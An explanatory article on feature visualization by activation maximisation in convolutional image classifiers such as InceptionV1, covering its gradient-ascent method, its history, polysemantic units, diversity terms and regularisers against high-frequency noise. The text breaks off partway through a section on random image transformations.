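# Feature visualization by activation maximisation in convolutional networks: how it works, what it has been used for, and how it was first tested

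## What is a feature visualization, and what does it try to show?

Feature visualization is a technique for studying image-recognition networks. It produces a synthetic image, also called a feature visualization, that strongly excites one chosen part of a network. A person then looks at the image to work out what that part responds to. If the image is covered in something like fur, the obvious guess is that the part detects fur. Researchers make these images by activation maximisation. They start from random noise and change the pixels step by step to make the chosen part respond more strongly. Most of the work concerns convolutional neural networks, the type of network behind the leap in image recognition in the early 2010s, and much of it concerns one classifier from 2014, InceptionV1.

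### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Its basic operation is to slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the number underneath it and adds up the results.

MIT's lecture notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) give a one-dimensional example. The image is a row of ten pixels, 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0. The filter has two weights, −1 and +1, so each output is a pixel minus its left-hand neighbour, and the full output is 0 0 1 0 0 −1 1 −1 0 0. The output is 1 where dark changes to light, −1 where light changes to dark, and 0 where nothing changes, so the filter detects edges. Convolutional networks usually then replace negative outputs with zero, which here would leave only the dark-to-light edges.

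One filter, applied at every position of a two-dimensional image, gives a two-dimensional grid of outputs. That grid is a channel, or feature map, and each number in it is an activation. A layer has many filters and therefore many channels. The filters of the next layer run across this whole stack of channels instead of the raw pixels, so they can respond to combinations of whatever the earlier filters picked up. In symbols, the activation of channel $z$ at position $(x, y)$ is

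$$a_z(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\; b_z + \sum_{i,j,c} w_z(i,j,c)\, u_c(x+i,\, y+j)\Big)$$

where $u_c$ is channel $c$ of the layer below, $w_z$ holds the filter's weights and $b_z$ is a constant. Each further layer also sees more of the image: a 3×3 filter on top of another 3×3 filter depends on a patch of 5×5 pixels. Pooling layers speed this up by shrinking the grid, typically by keeping only the largest number in each small window.

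Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet, and both names are still in use. The network takes an image of 224×224 pixels. Its first layer moves 64 filters of 7×7 pixels across the image two pixels at a time, which gives 64 channels of 112×112 numbers each. Most of the network consists of nine "Inception modules". Each module runs filters of 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 side by side, together with a pooling path, and stacks all their outputs. The grid gets coarser and the number of channels grows, from 28×28 positions and 256 channels after the first module, to 14×14 and 512 after the third, to 7×7 and 1,024 after the last. The network then averages each of those 1,024 channels to a single number, and a final layer combines the averages into 1,000 class scores, one for each kind of object.

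The 1,000 classes come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives its size as 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The yearly ImageNet contest used a subset with 1,000 categories, and in 2014 it provided about 1.2 million photographs for training and another 50,000 for validation. Some of the categories are very similar (Siberian husky and Eskimo dog are separate classes). InceptionV1 won that year. The correct class was not among its five highest-scoring classes for 6.67% of the images, when the results of seven networks were averaged over 144 crops of every image. With a single network and a single crop, the error rate was 10.07%. People use feature visualization to study a single network, not the average of seven.

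During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the class scores fit the labels. Nobody specifies what a channel in the middle of the network should detect. Feature visualization is meant to show what that channel responds to.

A "unit" is whichever part of the network a researcher chooses to study. It can be a neuron (one channel at one position), a whole channel, or a class score. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which set the standard for these images, mostly used whole channels, averaging the activation over all positions. Channels are a sensible choice because the nine modules of InceptionV1 output about 1.2 million individual activations but only 5,488 channels, and because one filter produces everything in a channel, so its neurons all detect the same pattern in different places. The literature uses these terms loosely. *Understanding Neural Networks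 via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey, uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably.

### Preferred stimuli, from the cat's cortex to deep networks

Neuroscientists had been asking the same question about brain cells for decades. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting small light and dark spots onto the retina. For about a month they got almost no results. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled that a cell then "went off like a machine gun" as they were inserting a glass slide with a black dot on it. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the slide's edge cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when that line lay within a narrow range of orientations.

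Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, reported on 303 such cells. They classed 233 as "simple". For these, they could usually predict which shape would work best from a map of the regions where light excited or inhibited the cell. For many simple cells the best stationary stimulus was a narrow slit of light, and turning it by more than five to ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. The other 70 cells were "complex", and maps made with small spots did not predict their behaviour. Hubel and Wiesel had to try many shapes on one of these cells before they found an effective stimulus, a thin horizontal slit.

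A cell's preferred stimulus is the image that excites it most. An experimenter studying a living cell can find this image only among the stimuli they try, and in 1958 researchers showed the right one by accident. With an artificial network, anyone who has the weights can calculate whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower a unit's activation, and change the image accordingly.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, a technical report from the Université de Montréal, were the first to state this as a general method for deep networks, and they gave activation maximisation its name. They began with the simpler idea of picking out the images in the dataset that activate a unit most. Then they remarked that in doing so they had "restricted ourselves needlessly", because one can search among all possible images:

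$$x^* = \underset{x \,:\, \lVert x \rVert = \rho}{\arg\max}\; h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, $\theta$ stands for the trained weights, which stay fixed, and $x$ is the image. The condition $\lVert x \rVert = \rho$ fixes the overall magnitude of the pixel values. Without it, the search could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast.

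Erhan and colleagues ran small experiments on networks that were not convolutional. They used two kinds of network that learn from images without labels, and trained them on 28×28-pixel handwritten digits and 12×12-pixel patches of natural scenes. They ran the search for each unit from nine random starting images and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer patterns looked like malformed digits, others like corners. When the team fed each unit's pattern back into the network, it mostly excited that unit and not the others. But with 20×20-pixel patches the search no longer settled on a single pattern, and the team left convolutional networks and larger images to future work. Four years later, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to convolutional image classifiers.

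### Finding an image or making one

Researchers have continued to use the dataset search that Erhan and colleagues set aside. They run every photograph in a collection through the network, record how strongly the unit responds to each, and look at the photographs with the strongest responses. Nguyen and colleagues describe looking at the top nine as common practice. These photographs are the unit's natural exemplars, and they are the obvious alternative to a feature visualization.

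The main complaint about using the photographs that most activate a unit is that they are ambiguous. If they show a bird on a branch, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch, and we can't tell which from the photographs alone. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives a similar example with a dog and a tennis ball. A synthetic image should avoid this problem, at least in principle, because optimisation should add a branch only if branches raise the activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say that optimisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to accompany the cause. This is the strongest argument for feature visualization, and it is an empirical claim about what people can learn from the images.

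Nguyen and colleagues add that a dataset may not contain the most informative image, because the space of possible images is vast, and that the training photographs are not always available to outsiders. Both points seem right. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also says that activation maximisation needs less computation than dataset search. This argument is weaker. It is plausible for a single unit, but one run through the photographs gives the activations of every channel, whereas each synthetic image needs its own optimisation. At the 2,560 steps per image that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used, making one image for each of the 5,488 channels takes about 14 million steps, compared with 50,000 passes through the network for the whole ImageNet validation set.

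Photographs also have the advantage of variety. A search returns many different images, including some that excite the unit only moderately, while optimisation generally returns one extreme case. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give the example of unit 143 in the layer mixed4a, the third Inception module. Its synthetic image shows eyes and downward curves, and anyone who saw only that image would conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When they made several synthetic images and forced them to differ, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. Although their article argued for synthesis, they settled the question with photographs, which were broadly consistent with this reading and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

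Both approaches differ from attribution, which people often confuse with them. Attribution is used to find which parts of a given image were responsible for the network's response. Its best-known product is the saliency map, which marks how much each pixel mattered. If a network labels a photograph of a husky in the snow as a wolf, a saliency map could indicate whether the snow or the animal's face drove that decision. A feature visualization of the "wolf" score involves no particular photograph and shows what would raise the score in general. People confuse the techniques partly because Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman presented both in the same paper, and because attribution has itself been called "feature visualization", as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert note.

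### Units that respond to unrelated things

Units often respond strongly to several unrelated things, although the explanation so far assumes that each responds to only one. Such units are called polysemantic, a term that appears in *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues on the inner workings of InceptionV1. For example, unit 55 of the layer mixed4e in that network responds to the faces of cats and foxes, and also to the bodies of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a similar unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and adds that as far as anyone can tell the cats and the cars share no underlying feature. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the different things such units respond to, gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans.

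Whether to call a unit varied or polysemantic depends on whether a human observer sees a common theme in what it responds to, so the boundary is not sharp. Another InceptionV1 unit responds to many kinds of balls, which look quite different but clearly belong together. Nguyen and colleagues mention a face unit, in a different network, that responds to both people and lions.

Both methods can miss part of what a polysemantic unit responds to. If a unit responds to cats and cars, a single synthetic image may show only a cat, and the nine top photographs may all be of cats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. Some later work therefore applies activation maximisation to other targets. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to features that a sparse autoencoder extracts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that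 learns to describe a layer's activations using a few active features at a time.

### Can people use the images to predict a unit's behaviour?

Erhan and colleagues observed that activation maximisation produces features and leaves the viewer to decide which examples would fit them. They also admitted having no objective measure for comparing their methods, and judged the pictures by eye. A picture can look meaningful and still mislead its viewer, as the dog's head did.

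A fairly direct way to find out how often that happens is to show someone the feature visualization of a unit, then two photographs they have not seen before, and ask which photograph excites the unit more. If the visualization conveys what the unit responds to, people should choose correctly far more often than chance. If synthesis has the advantage that its proponents describe, they should also do better than people who have seen only natural exemplars. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first controlled experiment of this kind, eleven years after the Montréal report. People who saw natural exemplars did better than people who saw feature visualizations.

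## How is an image optimised to excite a unit?

Activation maximisation treats the image as the unknown. The problem is to find

$$x^* = \underset{x}{\arg\max}\;\big[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the image as a list of pixel values (224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 for InceptionV1), and $a(x)$ is the chosen unit's activation for that image. $R(x)$ is a regulariser, a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, for instance because some pixels have extreme values. The number $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the weight of the penalty. The "arg max" is the image $x^*$ that makes the bracket as large as possible, not the largest value itself. Without a regulariser the result is mostly noise, but the procedure is the same for any penalty.

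### The loop

With so many unknowns and a deep network in between, there is no formula for the answer. Researchers climb towards it in small steps:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off the unit's activation.
3. Work backwards from the unit to the pixels to get the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the activation would rise if that value increased slightly.
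4. Change each pixel value by a small multiple of its entry in the gradient.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new image.

In symbols, with $\eta$ for the step size and the penalty included, step $t$ is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[\,a(x_t) - \lambda R(x_t)\,\big]$$

Backpropagation computes the gradient used to change the image. The same algorithm trains networks by working out how the weights should change, but here the weights stay fixed. It works backwards one layer at a time, and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* gives the rule for each kind of layer. A convolution passes the gradient through a flipped copy of its filter. The operation that replaces negative values with zero passes the gradient only where the original value was positive. A max-pooling layer sends the gradient to the position that held the largest value in each window. One backward pass computes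 all 150,528 entries of the image's gradient.

The details vary. Erhan and colleagues stopped when the activation had almost ceased to rise, whereas Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert always ran 2,560 steps, using Adam, a standard algorithm that adapts the step size for each variable separately. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman started from an image of zeros instead of noise, and added the average training photograph at the end. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, replaced the penalty with an operation $r$ that tidies up the image after every step, for example by blurring it slightly:

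$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)$$

This version is more flexible because $r$ need not correspond to any penalty function. Erhan and colleagues had already done something similar, rescaling the image after each step to the average magnitude of the images in the dataset.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and a unit computes $a(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. The activation could grow without limit if the pixel values could. For example, the image (60, 80) gives 500. We therefore hold the length of $x$, $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$, at 1.

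Start at (1, 0), where the activation is 3. A step of 0.1 times the gradient adds (0.3, 0.4) and leads to (1.3, 0.4). The length of that image is 1.36, and dividing by it gives (0.956, 0.294), with an activation of 4.04. Further steps continue the climb:

| Step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.294 | 4.04 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.484 | 4.56 |
| 3 | 0.799 | 0.601 | 4.80 |
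| 4 | 0.739 | 0.673 | 4.91 |
| 5 | 0.696 | 0.718 | 4.96 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.800 | 5.00 |

At (0.6, 0.8) the gradient points in the same direction as the image, so another step would only lengthen the image vector, and the rescaling would undo that.

The solution is the unit's weights, (3, 4), divided by their length, 5. This holds for any linear unit, because a weighted sum of pixels is largest, for a given length, when the pixels are proportional to the weights. Replacing the fixed length with the penalty $R(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, weighted by $\lambda$, gives the same pattern. The best image is then $(3, 4)/(2\lambda)$, so $\lambda$ changes only the contrast.

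For a linear unit like this one, the optimised image and its activation are enough to predict the response to every other image, because multiplying the image (0.6, 0.8) by the peak activation of 5 recovers the weights. Erhan and colleagues pointed out that units in the first layer of a network are also linear if their activation is measured before the non-linearity, so their best input is proportional to their filter. Those filters can be displayed directly, so activation maximisation is useful for deeper units, which have no filter in terms of pixels.

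### Units with several peaks

Deeper units are non-linear, so their gradient differs from image to image and the loop recalculates it at every step. They can also have many local maxima, which are images that no small change can improve, although a very different image might excite the unit more.

Max-pooling alone can cause this. Suppose a unit outputs the larger of $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and $4x_1 - 3x_2$, and the length of $x$ is again held at 1. (Networks usually receive pixel values with the average subtracted, so a negative value means darker than average.) At (1, 0), $4x_1 - 3x_2$ is larger, so the climb follows its gradient and ends at (0.8, −0.6). A climb from (0, 1) ends at (0.6, 0.8). The activation is 5 in both places. Each image shows only one of the two patterns the unit responds to, and nothing in it indicates that the other exists.

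Gradient ascent is guaranteed to find only a local maximum. For a unit with several maxima, Erhan and colleagues suggested averaging the resulting images, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all. In their main experiments this was hardly a problem, since nine random starts led to similar patterns with nearly equal activations. They could not tell whether this was luck or whether the units really had one dominant peak.

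The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues reports that, for convolutional classifiers, different random starts often converge to similar images. Yosinski and colleagues still found the differences useful, because they show what can change without lowering the unit's activation much. Their images varied more in higher layers, with a large jump between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, where each unit receives input from the entire layer below. I would not rely on random starts to find every peak, because they may change the details of an image more easily than the kind of object in it.

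### What to maximise

The quantity $a(x)$ need not be the output of a single neuron. Anything the network computes will do, as long as it has a gradient. *Feature Visualization* lists five options, where $a_z(p,q)$ is the activation of channel $z$ at position $(p,q)$:

| Objective | Quantity to maximise | What the image should show |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | $a_z(p,q)$ at one position | What a filter responds to in one place |
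| Channel | Average of $a_z(p,q)$ over all positions | What a filter responds to anywhere |
| Layer (DeepDream) | Sum of the squares of all activations in the layer | What the layer as a whole responds to |
| Class score, or logit | $S_c$, the score of class $c$ before the softmax | Evidence for the class |
| Class probability | $P_c$, the output of the softmax | An image that the network assigns to the class with confidence |

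With the neuron objective, only the pixels in the neuron's receptive field have a nonzero gradient, so the pattern appears there. The channel objective rewards the same pattern at every position and tends to fill the whole image with it. The layer objective, best known for the dreamlike pictures people made with it, squares each activation $a$. The gradient of $a^2$ is $2a$ times the gradient of $a$, so each neuron influences the image in proportion to how active it already is, and optimisation amplifies whatever the layer has begun to detect.

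Class score and class probability may sound interchangeable, but in practice they give different images. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

Only the differences between scores matter here. If there are two classes with scores of 5 and 3, the class with the higher score has a probability of 0.88. Raising its score to 7 increases the probability to 0.98, but so does lowering the other score to 1. An image can thus gain probability by removing evidence for other classes, without looking any more like the class in question. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman maximised the score for this reason:

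$$\underset{I}{\arg\max}\; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

where $I$ is the image and the penalty is the sum of its squared pixel values. They also tried the probability, and the results "were not visually prominent".

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better-looking images from the scores too, but they were not sure that this was the explanation. Perhaps it is simply harder to optimise through the softmax. The gradient of the probability, which the survey by Nguyen and colleagues sets out, makes this plausible:

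$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

The sum contains the push against the other classes, but the factor $P_c$ in front also scales the gradient. If the network at first spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes, $P_c$ is 0.001 and the optimisation starts very slowly. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes that factor, and the survey reports that this works well. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert tried an equivalent trick and saw no improvement over the raw probability. The results may differ because Nguyen's group used a learned prior, a model of what real images look like. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert agree that the probability becomes a sensible objective with a strong prior of that kind. I don't think these reports settle why the results differ.

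Maximising the score also has a weakness, because the scores of similar classes can rise with it. In the survey's example, an image that maximises the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to excite the "impala" unit strongly too. Such an image shows features the network associates with hartebeests, but not necessarily those it uses to distinguish them from impalas.

### Minimally activating images

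Stepping against the gradient instead of along it produces a minimally activating image, which lowers the unit's activation as far as possible. For the linear unit with two pixels, this image is (−0.6, −0.8), the negative of the maximally activating image, so it adds no information. For a non-linear unit, the two images can have quite different content.

Borowski and colleagues made images for their experiment by maximising or minimising a channel's average activation. They used the activations before the network replaces negative values with zero. After that step, every image that fails to excite the channel would have an average of exactly zero, which could not be minimised further.

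*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) proves that the images that maximise and minimise a unit, even taken together, guarantee very little about the rest of its behaviour. Suppose a viewer knows both images exactly, along with their activations, and wants to predict the activation for a new image. Guessing the midpoint of the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range between them. For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images guarantees a smaller error, because for every network there is another with the same extremes and very different behaviour in between. The viewer cannot even be sure whether the new activation will be closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

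This also applies to linear units if each pixel has a fixed range and the image as a whole does not have a fixed length. Let both pixels lie between 0 and 1. Then $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and $6x_1 + x_2$ both have their minimum, 0, at (0, 0) and their maximum, 7, at (1, 1). But the image (1, 0) gives 3 for the first unit, which is below the halfway point of 3.5, and 6 for the second, which is above it. The proofs allow reliable prediction for linear functions of a single input, but an image has many inputs.

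These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but they don't measure how often the units of trained networks mislead people in practice. The formal argument also assumes that the viewer sees only one image per extreme, whereas researchers can make more.

### Several images for one unit

Yosinski and colleagues found a channel that appeared to detect dog faces, judging by the nine photographs that excited it most. When they ran a webcam image through the network, the channel also responded to the flowers on a blanket. None of the nine photographs contained flowers, but the synthetic images, which they had made from several different random starts, partly showed them.

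When activation maximisation starts from a random image, chance determines which local maximum it reaches, and different areas of the image may even move towards different maxima. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman noticed that their class images mixed several aspects of a class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, dealt with this by choosing the starting images. For each class, they recorded the 4,096 activations that each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs produced in a late layer of the network. They reduced these activations to two dimensions, so that similar photographs lay close together, and divided the photographs into ten clusters. Then they averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started activation maximisation from that blurry average.

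The images for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red ones, and green ones still on the plant. Those for "movie theater" showed rows of seats in front of a stage and the outside of the building by day and by night. The team extended the method to hidden units by clustering the 1,000 validation photographs that excited each unit most. In the examples they chose, units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets, and the variety increased from the third layer up.

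The starting image influences the result but does not fully determine it. Optimisation starting from stuffed or cut-open peppers produced whole peppers, and for one hidden unit, starting from either a white photocopier or a truck produced a yellow dog. For the "fishing reel" class, starting from a photograph of a fish produced more fish and no reels, which suggests that fish alone raise the reel score. The number of clusters was chosen by hand, so ten images do not mean that a unit has ten facets.

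Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought this approach had limited success and proposed one that needs no photographs. They optimise several images at the same time and reward them for being different. Their measure of difference comes from style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the style of another picture. For each image they calculate a Gram matrix $G$ from the activations in a layer:

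$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p,q} a_i(p,q)\, a_j(p,q)$$

The entry $G_{ij}$ is large if channels $i$ and $j$ are strongly active at the same positions. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where they are, so moving the same dog's head to another corner makes little difference to it. The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images $m$ and $n$:

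$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_m \sum_{n \neq m} \frac{\text{vec}(G^{(m)}) \cdot \text{vec}(G^{(n)})}{\lVert \text{vec}(G^{(m)}) \rVert\, \lVert \text{vec}(G^{(n)}) \rVert}$$

Here $\text{vec}(G)$ is the matrix written as one list of numbers. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two such lists, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. Four identical images score −12, because they form twelve ordered pairs that each contribute −1. The score rises towards 0 as the images become less alike. The optimisation maximises this term together with the activations. Borowski and colleagues also added a diversity term when they made more than one image per channel.

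Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used this diversity term to obtain images without eyes for unit 143 of mixed4a, which suggested that the unit responds to fur rather than dogs' heads. Eyes that did appear would have been weaker evidence, because the term can add unrelated details, and they give eyes as an example. The differences between images can also be unnatural. For the unit that responds to balls, a football in one image and a tennis ball in another would be useful, but the term does not separate them cleanly. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues leaves open the more basic question of how different the images should be and how to measure that difference.

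The diversity term also revealed the mixture of cats, foxes and cars in unit 55 of mixed4e. Unlike with the fur, no broader description covers this mixture. Olah and colleagues returned to the unit in 2020 and concluded that it responds to the eyes and whiskers of cats, to furry legs and to the shiny fronts of cars. Elsewhere in the same network, they found a unit that detected only cars. The next layer spread that unit's output over several units that mainly detect dogs. They suspected that storing features this way lets the network use fewer units. Methods such as *PURE* (2024) try to separate such mixtures, which extra images can only reveal.

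## Why does plain optimisation produce noise, and what removes it?

Without a regulariser, gradient ascent raises a unit's activation but produces an image that is mostly fine-grained noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compare such images to optical illusions for neural networks. They found that tuning the step size did not help. Longer runs brought out some of what the unit detects, but the noise still dominated. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows an example for the "bell pepper" class of CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier that closely follows the 2012 network AlexNet. CaffeNet classifies the image as a bell pepper, but people can't recognise anything in it.

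This noise is "high-frequency". Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, and a wave's frequency is the number of times it repeats across the image. Low frequencies produce gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, while high frequencies produce changes from one pixel to the next. Hairs and sharp edges also consist largely of high frequencies, so it is hard to remove the noise without damaging them.

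### Why meaningless patterns excite a unit

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. In the survey's example, the network classifies an altered photograph of a school bus as an ostrich, although it still looks like a school bus to people. The method for making these images is activation maximisation starting from a photograph instead of noise, which helps explain why both produce similar patterns.

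Yosinski and colleagues point to an explanation from earlier work on adversarial examples, that networks behave almost linearly near any given image, so the effects of many tiny changes add up. If changing one pixel value in the right direction, by an amount too small to see, raises the activation by 0.001, then making such a change to all 150,528 values of an InceptionV1 image raises it by about 150. The changes only have to follow the gradient, which need not look like any object.

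Training does little to prevent this. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) describes classifiers as essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images they learned from. Such noise hardly ever occurs in photographs, so training doesn't reduce the response to it. The classifiers also have no "none of these" class for meaningless images.

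### Checkerboards in the gradient

This explains why meaningless images can excite a unit, but not why they are so fine-grained. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced part of the pattern to the layers that shrink the grid. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter two pixels at a time. If the filter is three pixels wide, it covers pixels 1 to 3 of a row, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 lie under two filter positions, whereas pixels 2, 4 and 6 lie under only one. In the backward pass, every filter position sends gradient to the pixels it covers. If all the weights are 1 and every output has a gradient of 1, pixels 2 to 6 receive

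$$1,\; 2,\; 1,\; 2,\; 1$$

In two dimensions the row and column patterns multiply, so some pixels receive four times as much gradient as others. In InceptionV1's first layer, where the filters are seven pixels wide, each pixel falls under three or four filter positions along a row and between nine and sixteen in two dimensions.

Even when a filter covers every pixel equally often, the gradient can be uneven because the weights within the filter differ. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give the example of a 2×2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a stride of 2. Every pixel lies under exactly one filter position, but when they calculated the gradient of the summed output for a 16×16 image, one pixel in each block of four had a gradient of −1 and the other three had 1. An extreme case is a 1×1 filter with a stride of 2, found in the widely used classifiers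 ResNet34 and ResNet50. Such a filter uses only a quarter of its inputs, so the other three quarters receive no gradient through it (*Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, 2023).

Max-pooling has a similar effect, because only the largest value in each window receives any gradient. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah suspected that it causes the less regular part of the noise. In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues found that the share of high frequencies in ResNet50's gradient jumped at each max-pooling layer. This also happened in an untrained network, so the architecture alone is enough to produce high-frequency gradients. The share was much lower when they replaced max-pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the window.

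Muzellec and colleagues also removed the high frequencies from the gradient and used the rest to predict how small changes to the image would affect the network's output. The predictions were almost as good as with the full gradient, so much of the gradient's fine detail seems dispensable, at least near photographs, where they measured it. This may not hold for activation maximisation, which follows the gradient for thousands of steps and ends up far from any photograph.

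Training may contribute too. Yosinski and colleagues found that, in the first layer of networks like AlexNet, the five edge filters for the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, while the five for the highest had an average of 5.4. A second-layer unit that combines both kinds may need much larger weights for the high-frequency filters, since their signals would otherwise be lost. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by the same weights, which would amplify high frequencies. Yosinski and colleagues call this a tentative hypothesis. It is compatible with the result for untrained networks, because both causes could be at work. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought that strides and pooling were an important part of the explanation, but that nobody fully understood the noise.

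### Penalising fine detail

The remedies differ in how strongly they constrain the image. The search produces adversarial patterns if it has no constraint, and the strongest possible constraint limits it to real photographs from the dataset. Most methods developed by 2017 lie between these extremes.

The most direct approach is to penalise high frequencies. Mahendran and Vedaldi used a penalty on the differences between neighbouring pixels, known as total variation:

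$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

For the row of pixels 0 1 0 1 0 1 the penalty is 5, and for 0 0 0 1 1 1 it is 1. The exponent $\beta$ affects the penalty for gradual edges. A sudden jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty whether $\beta$ is 1 or 2. The same change spread over ten steps of 0.1 still adds 1 with $\beta = 1$, but only 0.1 with $\beta = 2$. The squared version therefore penalises blurred edges less than sharp ones. Strictly speaking, only $\beta = 1$ is total variation, although Mahendran and Vedaldi had used the name for the squared version in earlier work.

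Blurring the image slightly after each step has a similar effect. A blur shrinks every wave by a fixed proportion, and fine waves shrink the most. Suppose a coarse wave loses 1% of its strength with each blur and a fine wave loses half, while the gradient adds 1 to both at every step. The coarse wave levels off at 99 and the fine wave at 1. A fine pattern can survive, but only if the gradient adds much more to it at each step. *Feature Visualization* describes blurring as equivalent to a penalty on each wave that depends on its frequency.

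Blurring and penalising total variation both suppress real detail along with the noise, so the image for a unit that detects thin stripes or fur will be too smooth. A bilateral filter reduces this problem by averaging each pixel mainly with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert considered it only a slight improvement.

Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring with three other operations. The first, L2 decay, multiplies all pixel values by a number slightly below 1 at each step, which prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the image. The other two set unimportant pixels to zero, because otherwise the whole image fills up with patterns that each add a little to the activation. One removes the pixels with the smallest values. The other removes those that contribute least to the activation, estimated as

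$$\Big|\sum_{c} x_c \,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_c}\Big|$$

where $c$ runs over the three colours of a pixel. This needs only one backward pass, whereas deleting each pixel in turn to see what changes would need one forward pass per pixel.

Each operation helped on its own, but some of them made the images worse or stopped the optimisation from working when they were too strong. The team therefore tried 300 random combinations and picked four whose results complemented each other:

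| L2 decay per step | Blur | Smallest pixels removed | Least contributing pixels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Width 0.5, every 4 steps | 50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | None | 20% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | Width 1.0, every 4 steps | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | Width 0.5, every 4 steps | 0% | 90% |

They considered the third combination the best single choice, but recommended looking at all four. For the "gorilla" class, the first showed a few important regions, the second mostly fine patterns and the third mostly coarse ones. A viewer who saw only one of these images could easily mistake a property of the settings for a property of the unit. The team also chose the settings by looking at the images, so they optimised for results they found recognisable.

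Some of these images had large-scale structure, such as beetles more than 100 pixels long. Yosinski and colleagues took this as a sign that a classifier learns more than the details that distinguish one object from another, for instance that a jaguar has four legs as well as spots. Many other images were less coherent. Nguyen and colleagues describe images for "bell pepper" with several pieces of pepper scattered around. They leave open whether the network had learned only the shiny skin or the method was at fault. A search that changes one pixel at a time can easily raise the activation by adding another patch of skin, but has difficulty arranging all the patches into one pepper.

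### Shifting, scaling and rotating the image

Another way to remove noise is to move the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that work in many positions can build up. The search then maximises an average over random transformations $t$:

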